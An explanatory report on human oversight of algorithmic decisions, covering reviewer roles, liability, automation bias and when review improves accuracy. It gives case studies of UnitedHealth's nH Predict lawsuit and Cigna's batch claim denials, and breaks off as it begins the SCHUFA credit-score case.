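# Human-in-the-Loop Control of Algorithmic Decisions: Defining Human Roles, Liability and the Effect of AI on Human Judgement

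## What it means to keep a human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who takes part in an individual decision that an algorithm also shapes. A loan officer who sees a credit score before answering an applicant is in the loop, and so is a doctor who reads a scan on which software has outlined a suspicious patch. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the idea to aviation, where the person's role was to prevent harm, to the debate on autonomous weapons, where the person had to authorise consequential actions, and to machine learning, where people's answers trained the model. Firms and governments now use the phrase mostly as an assurance that a person makes or checks the final decision, which rules often require. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of more than forty government policies in the United States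 that require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in them.

In this report, a recommendation is anything the algorithm gives the person, such as a score, a ranking, an estimate, a draft or a proposed action. The reviewer is the person who sees the recommendation and can accept or change it. An override is a decision by the reviewer that departs from the recommendation. The provider is the firm that makes an AI system, and the deployer is the firm that uses the system in its own work.

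A person can be in the loop without being useful. Crootof and colleagues, who are law professors, deliberately leave effectiveness out of their definition because lawmakers often put people into automated processes without making sure they can do the job. Under this definition, a clerk who must confirm four hundred refusals an hour and has no authority to withhold confirmation is still in the loop. The clerk is doing nominal review, which exists on paper but has no real chance of changing the outcome.

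### Three arrangements

In the first arrangement, the process waits for a human act, so no decision is made if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call such a person a gate. This is a reviewer in the ordinary sense, someone who sees a recommendation and decides each case.

In the second arrangement, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in to stop or redirect it. Baum and Laux call this person a switch, though the more common term is "human on the loop". A program that acts once someone clicks "approve" has a gate, while one that acts after thirty seconds unless someone clicks "stop" has a switch. The two can look similar on a screen, but with a switch the default is to act, so a distracted person lets everything through.

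In the third arrangement, a person sets the rules and limits in advance, or reads the totals afterwards and adjusts the system, without handling individual cases. This arrangement has no settled name. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it "over the loop". The European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI list "human-in-command" beside the other two approaches, and *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) explains that term as ultimate human authority over a system, even where it runs autonomously. Baum and Laux treat rule-setting and periodic checks as further forms of being on the loop. Crootof and colleagues instead broaden "in the loop" to include a monitor who can change an individual decision. A firm's label for its arrangement is therefore weak evidence of what its staff do.

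In an example from Baum and Laux, one car can combine all three kinds of human involvement. The driver must confirm each lane change. The car picks its own route unless the driver changes it. In an emergency, it brakes too fast for anyone to intervene, though someone can adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

Each arrangement has a different weakness. The gate's approvals can become routine, until the person no longer exercises any judgement. The monitor has to stay alert to a process in which they have no active part, which people do badly. The person who reads last month's totals may improve next month's decisions, but is too late to prevent last month's refusals. Elapsed time matters less than whether the decision has already taken effect. If a firm holds a batch of decisions until someone has looked through it, that person can still prevent a wrong one, even a week later.

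Where to draw the loop is also partly a matter of choice. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a lift, which has had no human in the loop since operators were replaced if the task is only to move the cabin to the requested floor, but includes every passenger if the task also covers choosing the floor. A firm deciding a claim or a loan can likewise draw the loop widely enough to include a person who handles a step close to the one that determined the outcome.

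### What the person is there to do

Saying that a human makes the final decision does not specify what purpose the human serves. Crootof and colleagues distinguish nine roles and do not claim that the list is complete.

| Role | What the person is there to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Improve the decision | A doctor adjusts a treatment's estimated risk because this patient, a Jehovah's Witness, refuses blood transfusions |
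| Resilience | Take over, or stop the system, when it fails | A pilot takes the controls when the autopilot sends the plane into a dive |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | A parole official explains a refusal, so that the prisoner can accept or contest it |
| Dignitary | Treat the person concerned as a person and not as a data record | A judge passes sentence in court instead of a program |
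| Accountability | Answer for the result | A physician keeps the authority, and the responsibility, for a diagnosis that software suggested |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that someone has done something about automation | An official signs a form because the procedure has a box for a signature |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A trader has to approve each order from a high-speed trading program |
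| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence | A work rule keeps a driver in the cab of a truck that can drive itself |
| Interface | Connect the system with its users | A tax adviser enters a client's figures and explains the result |

The corrective role is the one firms usually have in mind, and it covers three different tasks. The doctor in the table fits a general estimate to a particular patient. A police officer who checks a match from a facial recognition system may be there to correct bias, since such systems have made more mistakes with Black women than with White men. The third task is to catch plain errors, such as those made by MIDAS, a system Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used to detect fraud. MIDAS flagged claimants, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them no longer checked, charged those who did not reply, and began to take money from their wages and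 tax refunds, all without human involvement. A later audit put the error rate at 93%. Where a person had reviewed the accusation, the rate was much lower but still high, at 44%. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of review.

These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies decisions must understand how the system reached them but need not be able to change them. Someone who absorbs blame only has to be present. Problems arise when a firm or regulator gives one person several of these roles but equips them for only one. Crootof and colleagues mention the clerk at a motor vehicle office who faces an angry customer and can offer only "that's all the computer will let me do". The clerk serves as interface, stand-in and target but has no power to correct the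 result.

Roles can also conflict. Slowing a process down for safety makes it harder to meet a review quota, and the same employee may be expected to do both. Professions with jobs to protect have an incentive to describe a warm-body role as a corrective one. A doctor can fill both roles, but not if the doctor makes more mistakes than the software would have made alone. Baum and Laux see a further conflict when the person who runs a process must also oversee it, because taking part in the work erodes the distance that oversight needs. Users of AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf, take on even more roles. They pursue their own goals while granting permissions, checking accuracy, judging safety and foreseeing side effects. Mitchell and colleagues describe the result as approval fatigue, in which people keep clicking but stop paying close attention to what they approve.

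### Responsibility, accountability and liability

The accountability role raises the question of who answers for a bad decision, and in what sense. Moral responsibility means that a person can fairly be praised or blamed, which normally requires some control over what happened and some chance of knowing about it. Accountability is the obligation to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences, such as a manager, a regulator or a court. Liability is a legal duty to pay or bear a penalty for harm or breach.

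Three kinds of liability recur wherever firms use algorithms, though the details vary by country. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Professional negligence occurs when a professional causes harm by failing to use the care and skill of a reasonably competent member of the profession. Product liability makes the manufacturer, and sometimes the seller, pay for harm from a defective product, often without proof of carelessness.

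A single error can lead to several kinds of legal claim. If a radiologist and her software both miss a tumour, the patient might sue her for negligence, the hospital as her employer, and the software provider for a defective product. It is not obvious which claim would succeed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), it is uncertain whether existing liability law can deal with harm from general-purpose AI, because such harm is hard to trace to a design choice and responsibility is spread across model developers, application builders, deployers and users.

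The person blamed for an accident does not always control the system involved. In August 2017 the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The captain had put an error-prone new navigation system into manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let helmsmen transfer the steering between stations without noticing. The display showed which station had control, but in type too small for the two helmsmen to catch. The Navy found the captain at fault and brought criminal charges against him. In the account that Crootof and colleagues rely on, nobody who developed or deployed the system faced any known consequences. They argue that a human may fairly be held responsible for a final decision if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make it. A person who lacks these is what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone,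 someone who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control.

### How people treat a recommendation

Even a reviewer with full authority has to notice that something is wrong, and seeing the recommendation affects that.

Automation bias means following an automated recommendation, or overlooking a problem the system missed, despite evidence that the system is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of resulting error in its summary of the research. In an error of commission, the person acts on incorrect advice, as when a nurse gives a dose that the software miscalculated. In an error of omission, the person overlooks a problem that the system did not flag, as when a nurse misses a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared. Omissions are harder to find afterwards because the file contains no bad recommendation.

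In a randomised experiment reported by Bengio and colleagues, 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. A form that lets reviewers accept a suggestion with one click but requires a written explanation to change it may well have a similar effect, even if the firm's policy requires independent judgement.

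Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or answer one sees. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Anchoring does not depend on trust in machines, and a colleague's guess can have the same effect. For example, a surveyor who would have valued a house at 300,000 might see an AI system's estimate of 240,000 and write down 255,000. The firm's records will show that the surveyor overrode the estimate, but not that seeing it lowered the valuation by 45,000.

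People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject or discount an algorithm's advice even though following it would give better results. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes people who keep to their own, often inferior, intuition even after seeing evidence that the algorithm performs better. Ignoring a bad algorithm does not count as aversion, since that is part of a reviewer's job. The same reviewer may well show both tendencies, approving routine cases with little scrutiny while distrusting the system on dramatic ones.

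Deskilling, the loss of a person's unaided ability after working with automation, happens more slowly. Lisanne Bainbridge described it in 1983 as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who learn a task with AI from the start may never acquire the skill. A firm's first-month measurements of its reviewers may therefore be inaccurate by the third year, even if the reviewers are the same people.

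### When review makes decisions more accurate

For a decision with two possible answers, such as grant or refuse, a little algebra shows what a reviewer must achieve. Let the algorithm be right with probability *a*. Let the reviewer override a share *d* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its right ones. The final decision is correct in two situations. Either the algorithm was right and the reviewer left it alone, which happens with probability *a*(1 − *f*), or the algorithm was wrong and the reviewer overrode it, which happens with probability (1 − *a*)*d*. With only two answers, overriding the wrong one always gives the right one. So

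joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*.

Without review the accuracy is *a*. Subtracting *a* leaves (1 − *a*)*d* − *af*, the errors corrected minus the errors added. Review helps only if this is positive, which means that

*d*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

At 90% accuracy the right-hand side is 9, so the reviewer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. At 99% the ratio must exceed 99.

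| Algorithm right | Wrong ones overridden (*d*) | Right ones overridden (*f*) | Errors corrected per 1,000 cases | Errors added per 1,000 cases | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 5% | 50 | 45 | 90.5% |
| 90% | 50% | 10% | 50 | 90 | 86% |
| 99% | 50% | 5% | 5 | 49.5 | 94.55% |

The reviewer in the top row catches half of the algorithm's mistakes, overrides one correct recommendation in twenty, and raises accuracy by half a percentage point. With the better algorithm, the same reviewer lowers accuracy by more than four points. To improve accuracy there while still catching half the mistakes, the reviewer would have to override fewer than about one correct recommendation in two hundred.

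In practice, *d* is unlikely to stay constant as the algorithm improves. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) quotes a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers stop looking for mistakes when they almost never see one, so a better algorithm needs a more selective reviewer but makes the reviewer less likely to be paying attention.

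When an algorithm is usually wrong, almost any reviewer helps. If 93% of MIDAS's unreviewed accusations were wrong, then *a* was 7% for those cases and the required ratio was below 0.08. Tossing a coin over each accusation would have raised the accuracy to 50%.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the algorithm overall can still improve the result by intervening selectively, provided the overrides fall mostly on the algorithm's mistakes. A clinician who knows one fact missing from the data can do this. A reviewer who ignores the recommendation and always decides alone helps only if their own accuracy is higher than *a*.

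The formula also weights all errors equally, though they are seldom equally harmful. Suppose the reviewer sees only recommendations to refuse a claim, and a wrongful refusal does ten times the harm of a wrongful payment. At 90% accuracy, the required ratio then drops from 9 to 0.9, and even a fairly poor reviewer is worth having. A firm that relies on this argument should be able to state how much weight it gives each kind of error.

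### What agreement does not reveal

A high rate of agreement with an algorithm, which critics of automated processes often point to, is little evidence on its own of how well people review its decisions, because both rubber-stamping and careful review of a good algorithm can produce it. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time. A perfect reviewer overrides all of its mistakes and nothing else, and so agrees with it in 90% of cases. A reviewer who reverses one case in ten at random agrees just as often, but joint accuracy is then 82% instead of 100%. If the algorithm were right 99% of the time, a reviewer who agreed with it in less than 99% of cases would certainly be making mistakes.

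Telling them apart requires looking at the cases in which the recommendation was wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, measures how often a person who first judged a case correctly switches to the wrong answer after seeing the system's bad advice. The measure, which comes from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, requires a record of the first judgement, made before the recommendation appeared, and some way to establish the right answer. A firm that logs only final decisions has neither, so *d* and *f* cannot be calculated, and neither the firm nor its critics can use them to support their case.

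Accuracy is only one purpose of human review. An official whose job is to explain refusals can do it well without overriding any of them, and a trader whose job is to slow down a program succeeds by taking time. Crootof and colleagues doubt that an algorithm predicts reoffending better than judges do, but they accept that even if one did, the defendant's dignity and the need for reasons might still favour a human judge. A firm that justifies human review on such grounds needs different evidence from one that says review will reduce mistakes.

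The people in a process also sometimes disagree about what a good decision is. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the person who sets the goals and picks the algorithm from the person who decides each case. Their example is a public employment service in which an algorithm predicts a job seeker's chances and recommends support such as a training course, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Those in charge may want to bring more people from a disadvantaged group into training. A caseworker who does not know this may give the places to the people who seem most likely to find a job. Each override looks sensible on its own, but together they undo the policy. In an experiment on a standard dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that reviewers could shift the overall results significantly even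 with a limit on how many recommendations they could change.

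## A health insurer's length-of-stay predictions: the nH Predict case

Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The government pays a private insurer for each member, and the insurer decides, within Medicare's rules, what care to cover. Some of the hardest decisions concern people leaving hospital after a fall, a stroke or an operation. They may need weeks of nursing and physiotherapy in a skilled nursing facility before they can manage at home, and the insurer has to decide when to stop paying.

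Since July 2019, UnitedHealthcare, the insurance arm of UnitedHealth Group, has given much of this work to naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. Its staff use a program called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will stay. In November 2023, patients and their families sued in federal court in Minnesota, claiming that UnitedHealth let the program decide in place of doctors. UnitedHealth replies that only doctors deny coverage. naviHealth does employ doctors for that purpose, so the dispute is about how much of the decision is still open when a case reaches them.

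### From prediction to notice of non-coverage

nH Predict compares a new patient with earlier ones. The plaintiffs, in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), describe a database of six million patients, which the program searches for people with a similar diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February, lists what comes out: the expected length of stay, the likely gains in function, the intensity of therapy, the help the patient will need at discharge, the risk of a return to hospital, and where similar patients went next. UnitedHealth calls it a care support tool, useful for arranging home help or ordering safety equipment in good time. Its health services division, Optum, has also pointed out that this is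 not generative AI, according to the trade publication Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*.

Medicare pays for a stay in a skilled nursing facility if, among other conditions, the patient needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and can in practice get it only as an inpatient there. This test does not depend on any of these estimates, so a patient may fail it on day 5 or still meet it on day 40, however long similar patients stayed.

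On UnitedHealth's account, a case moves through naviHealth like this:

1. Before the patient enters the facility, one of about 460 care coordinators reviews the request for admission. This is prior authorisation.
2. Once the patient is there, one of about 1,500 other coordinators follows the stay and sets dates for checking whether it is still medically necessary. nH Predict helps the coordinator choose those dates.
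3. On each date the coordinator collects the facility's records, then either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director.
4. The medical director, a licensed physician, reviews the patient's clinical information and decides whether Medicare's criteria still cover the stay.
5. If the answer is no, the patient receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, which gives the date when payment ends. The patient can appeal to a Quality Improvement Organization, an outside body with the power to reinstate coverage.

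The coordinators are nurses, physiotherapists and other licensed professionals. They may approve care but not deny it. Only the medical directors can deny care, and there are about 122 of them, roughly one for every sixteen coordinators. UnitedHealth says that the directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, and that coordinators have not used the program for any part of prior authorisation since May 2023. These statements rest on written declarations by two witnesses, Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler, and no court has yet tested them at trial.

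On paper, this design is better than many. A coordinator in a hurry can only err in the patient's favour, and every refusal needs a physician. But the program does affect the timing of reviews, and patients can lose coverage only when they are reviewed. If each review carried a 5% chance of a mistaken denial, a patient would face a risk of just under 10% over two reviews and about 26% over six. A short prediction can bring the first review forward and leave time for more reviews. UnitedHealth stresses that the coordinator sets the schedule by clinical judgement and is free to depart from the program. Even if no medical director ever looked at a prediction, the predictions could still have changed which patients lost coverage and when.

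### Frances Walter's seventeenth day

*Denied by AI* (2023), by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT, describes the best-documented case of an insurer ending payment at about the time an algorithm predicted a patient would be ready to leave care. Frances Walter was 85, lived alone in Wisconsin and had a shattered left shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm estimated that she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Her medical notes from that month, June 2019, recorded pain at the top of the scale, and she could not dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help.

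She appealed. More than a year later, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her thousands of dollars for over three weeks of further care. By then she had used up her savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with little money.

Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, a Wisconsin company, not UnitedHealthcare, although people often tell her story alongside the lawsuit against UnitedHealth. Security Health Plan stopped paying in June 2019, the month before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare and nearly a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth. Her case is evidence of what one insurer did with naviHealth's prediction, but it is not direct evidence about UnitedHealth's staff.

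A forecast of how long a patient will need care makes a bad deadline for ending payment. If 16.6 days is roughly the middle of the range for patients like Walter, about half of them need longer even when the forecast is good, and an insurer that stopped paying for everyone on the predicted day would stop too early for that half. The estimate is also based on what the database records about people, while a patient's pain on a particular morning, or a drug she cannot take, is in her notes. The reviewer's job is to fit the general estimate to the particular patient.

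### Targets tied to the prediction

Staff targets may explain why a trained nurse or physiotherapist would stay close to the predicted length of stay when the patient's notes suggested a different one. In a second STAT article, *UnitedHealth used algorithms to deny care, staff say* (2023), Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth had set its staff a target of keeping actual stays within 3% of the predicted days, and had then tightened it to 1%. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, a newsletter post by a critic of the industry, dates the 1% target to 2023 and attributes it to naviHealth's internal documents. The plaintiffs also cite the 1% figure and allege that employees who departed from the predictions faced discipline and dismissal, whatever the patient needed.

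UnitedHealth Group denies this in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September. It gives a one-line denial of each of the two paragraphs that contain the allegation, but does not say what targets the staff did have. Journalists have reported the targets and the plaintiffs allege them, but no court has found that they existed.

If the targets did exist, they left little room to depart from the prediction. One per cent of 16.6 days is four hours, and 3% is twelve. Applied to each patient, either margin would in effect require the stay to end on the predicted day. The target may instead have applied to a coordinator's average. For a coordinator with twenty patients whose predicted stays average 17 days, or 340 days in all, the 3% margin would allow about ten extra days in total and the 1% margin about three and a half. One patient who needs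 two more weeks exceeds either allowance, and the coordinator could then meet the target only by having others leave sooner than predicted.

The coordinator can still approve another week for a patient who needs it, but each such approval now counts against her. Although she cannot deny care, she can shorten a stay by scheduling the review earlier or by referring a doubtful case to a medical director when she might have approved it herself. A target gives her a reason to do both. The director then decides each case individually, as UnitedHealth says, but decides more of them. Wrongful refusals can therefore rise without anyone being told to deny care, because even a careful physician who wrongly refuses one referral in fifty will wrongly refuse more people when referrals double.

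UnitedHealth's own description of the process suggests that coordinators matter to the outcome. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins noted the company's statement that thousands of employees, including both coordinators and directors, had been involved in decisions to issue notices of non-coverage. With 122 physicians now on the staff, most of those employees must be coordinators.

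There is a case for benchmarks. Congress set up Medicare Advantage partly so that private plans would control costs, as UnitedHealth reminds the court, and a manager who sees that one facility keeps similar patients twice as long as another has good reason to ask why. In principle, a target of staying close to the prediction would also protect patients from leaving too early. The problems are the narrow margin and the consequences for coordinators who miss it. A coordinator who is asked about an unusual stay can point to the patient's notes, but the score counts the stay against her whatever the notes show.

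Such a target also makes the program look more accurate than it is. If staff adjust stays to fit the predictions, the recorded stays will match them, and a manager may take this as proof of accuracy. If the firm then adds those stays to its database, later predictions will be based partly on stays that staff cut short to match earlier ones. A firm that wants its reviewers to judge independently has to assess them on something other than how often they agree with the program.

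### What the denial rates can show

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for prior authorisation of post-acute care, the care that follows a hospital stay, in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, the refusal rate in 2022 was about nine times that of 2019. Elkins cites the report in her March order and says that the denial rate more than doubled after UnitedHealthcare began using "naviHealth and nH Predict".

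In July 2019 UnitedHealthcare brought in a new manager, naviHealth, which had its own staff, training, procedures and commercial aims as well as the nH Predict program. A comparison of the years before and after measures the combined effect of these changes. The pandemic also disrupted hospital and nursing home admissions in the middle of the period. nH Predict could have caused all of a rise of this size, but so could an instruction from naviHealth to its staff to be stricter.

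Data on naviHealth's decisions without the program would help separate the two. Something close to that exists for admissions, since UnitedHealth says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for admission requests by May 2023. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) examines requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. DistilINFO, a trade site, reports that naviHealth handled about half of the requests in the study and denied 14% of them, a higher rate than when insurers reviewed requests themselves or used other contractors. The insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

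A companion report on long-term care hospitals and inpatient rehabilitation supports the same conclusion. UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict in these settings, and Elkins found that the plaintiffs had offered no evidence to the contrary. According to the American Hospital Association, which represents the hospitals on the other side of these disputes, UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Health denied coverage there at significantly higher rates than other insurers in 2024. If UnitedHealth's account of where it uses the program is right, insurers can have high denial rates without nH Predict. This partly defends the tool but does less to defend the company. It also doesn't show what the program did before 2023 or what it does now during a stay, which is what the lawsuit is mostly about.

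The lawsuit also made famous a "90% error rate", which refers only to denials that were appealed. The plaintiffs allege, on information and belief, that over 90% of these are reversed on internal appeal or before a federal administrative judge. The figure does not measure the error in the program's length-of-stay predictions, which would be given in days. It may also not apply to denials that were never appealed, because people who appeal may have stronger cases and may send in records that the first reviewer never saw.

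According to PALTmed (2026), an association for clinicians in long-term care, the 19 insurers in the inspector general's study denied 12% of admission requests. Patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95% of those they reconsidered on appeal. For every 10,000 requests, that is 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals. If the 984 denials that nobody appealed were all correct, about 17% of all denials were wrong. If they were wrong as often as the appealed ones, 95% were. The true rate can't be determined from the appeals alone, but a review process with 95% of its contested denials reversed is hard to defend as careful.

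The plaintiffs' other figure, that only 0.2% of people appeal, is even weaker evidence because it comes from a study of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, not Medicare Advantage. In the inspector general's sample, the appeal rate was about 18%. The argument based on the figure still holds in a weaker form, since more than four in five patients accepted a denial that they might well have overturned.

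### The lawsuit over who decides

Gene Lokken, whose estate leads the case, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. UnitedHealth agrees that it covered his stay in a nursing facility from 1 to 20 July, and that he received physiotherapy early that month. It then stopped paying, saying that more days were "not medically necessary". His family appealed without success and, by their account, paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later. They say that UnitedHealth never looked at notes in which his physiotherapist recorded paralysis and weakness, which UnitedHealth denies. The complaint gives no predicted length of stay for him, although later accounts say that an algorithm decided when his coverage should end. His prediction, if there was one, therefore can't be compared with the date his coverage ended, as Walter's can.

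The Estate of Gene B. Lokken and the other plaintiffs describe what repeated reviews were like for one patient, Glennette Kell. Her doctor referred her for about three months of care after emergency surgery on her leg. She entered the facility on 30 August 2023, and two weeks later UnitedHealth told her that coverage would end on 16 September. A second denial reached her on 26 September, the day before an outside reviewer reversed the first. A third came on 5 October, and the outside reviewer upheld it. After each denial she asked which doctor had made the decision, and she says the company refused to tell her. A physician may well have judged her case, but a physician she cannot identify can hardly fill the accountability role towards her.

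The plaintiffs originally brought many claims, including breach of fiduciary duty. On 13 February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of them because the federal Medicare Act overrides state law on what an insurer must cover. Two claims survived, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that is implied in contracts. They survived because UnitedHealthcare's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out a member's benefits, said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court can decide whether the company followed this document without ruling on anybody's medical needs. In June 2025 Tunheim confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of the Evidence of Coverage documents.

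This makes the case an unusually direct test of a promise of human review. The plaintiffs can win without showing that any denial was medically wrong, and proving that many were would not guarantee a win. If the documents had not said who decides, the case would probably have ended in February 2025. It is still unsettled what counts as a decision by a physician. UnitedHealth says the issue is whether it used nH Predict in place of its medical directors, and that it never did. Physicians may have decided every denial, but a prediction, and perhaps a target, may have determined which cases they decided and when. That possibility is less convenient for both sides, and no court has yet ruled on whether such an arrangement would keep the promise.

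The evidence on this point should now emerge. UnitedHealth tried to limit the exchange of documents to the named patients and to the narrow question of replacement, and Elkins refused. Her March order requires the company to hand over:

- performance evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors involved in post-acute care, back to November 2017;
- documents on how nH Predict works, what its makers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant physicians' decisions;
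- documents on the savings that UnitedHealth expected from post-acute care when it bought naviHealth;
- the records of its internal AI review board on nH Predict, and the names of the board's members.

The pay and evaluation records should show whether the 1% target existed. UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the program's source code, rules or underlying data, so outside experts will not be able to rebuild the model, but they may not need to for a contract claim about who made the decision. Elkins left the central question, whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage determinations, for a later stage.

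In the latest dispute, which is about money, the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) proposes one way to measure the loss. It argues that members overpaid because their premiums were for a claims process run by people, which they did not get. On that theory, human review is part of the product and has its own price, so even a member who got all the care she needed could have paid too much. UnitedHealth wants to invoke the filed-rate doctrine, which stops courts from second-guessing a price that a company has filed with its regulator. The plaintiffs objected that UnitedHealth had raised this defence years too late, but Elkins allowed it on 1 September 2026, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026).

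No court has certified a class, so the named plaintiffs do not yet formally represent anyone else. In May, *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and set December 2027 as the target for the case to be ready for trial. Elkins has since moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates for the rest, so those later dates may also slip. Nearly three years after the suit began, no court has decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts.

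### Cigna's batches and the rules on who may deny

Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action. Cigna, where physicians played a different part, is the more instructive comparison. Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong of the news organisation ProPublica described its process in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). A system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) compared the test or treatment on a claim with the diagnoses for which Cigna would cover it. If they did not match, the system put the claim in a batch for refusal, which a company doctor signed without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

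Cigna replied that PxDx simply matches codes, uses no AI, and mostly covers cheap, routine tests that patients have already had, so nobody goes without care. If the matching is right, a doctor's reading of the file might add little, but then the signature adds nothing either and the doctor's role is nominal. The two insurers' arrangements would fail at different points. At Cigna, a physician had formal authority over every denial but no time to use it. UnitedHealth says the physician at naviHealth does examine each case, and the doubt there is about pressure on the people who choose which cases the physician sees. Measuring the time spent on each file would reveal the problem at Cigna but not the one at naviHealth.

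Federal rules for Medicare Advantage require a physician or another suitably expert health professional to review any denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In a 2023 regulation, in force for coverage from January 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, told insurers to base such decisions on the patient's own history, notes and doctors' recommendations. Its February 2024 guidance addressed the kind of prediction nH Predict makes. An insurer may use an algorithm to help predict the length of a stay, but it cannot end care based on the prediction alone; the patient must no longer meet the conditions for coverage.

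Several states have passed laws for the insurance they regulate, which mostly excludes Medicare Advantage, and the laws' requirements differ. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to make denials on medical grounds and forbids AI tools from making them. Taken by itself, that requirement would allow a doctor to sign a denial in a second. Arizona's House Bill 2175, which took effect in July 2026, goes further by requiring the medical director to use independent medical judgement and not to rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Texas's Senate Bill 815 of 2025 bars using an automated system to make a denial "wholly or partly".

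The Texas wording is the strictest, and it would raise the hardest question for a process like naviHealth's, which is whether a program that helps choose the date of a review has partly made the denial that follows. All of these provisions address the denial and the person responsible for it, but a length-of-stay target would act earlier, by influencing coordinators who do not issue denials.

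## Credit scores and the law on who made the decision: the SCHUFA case

In July 2018 a woman in Germany applied for a loan of 5,000 euros, and the bank turned her down. SCHUFA, a private credit bureau, had sent the bank a score of 85.96% for her. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade news report on what appears to be her case, reports that the bank classed this as a "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA had no record of a missed payment. She asked SCHUFA how it had reached the score. SCHUFA outlined its method in broad terms but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret, and said that its customers make the actual decisions.

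The bank could reply that it had not calculated the score and could not explain it. In the nH Predict case, one company owned the program and employed the doctors. Here the algorithm and the person who used its result were in different companies, and each company could say that the other had made the automated decision.

SCHUFA calculates a person's score by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics and looking at how those people have behaved. Read literally, a score of 85.96% means that about 86 in 100 people in the group would pay as agreed. A bank that refuses the whole group turns away those 86 to avoid the other 14. That may be a sound way to manage lending, but it doesn't involve judging whether this particular woman would pay.

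### Why the Court treated the score as a decision

The woman complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in 2020. She then went to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which put the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU answered on 7 December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*.

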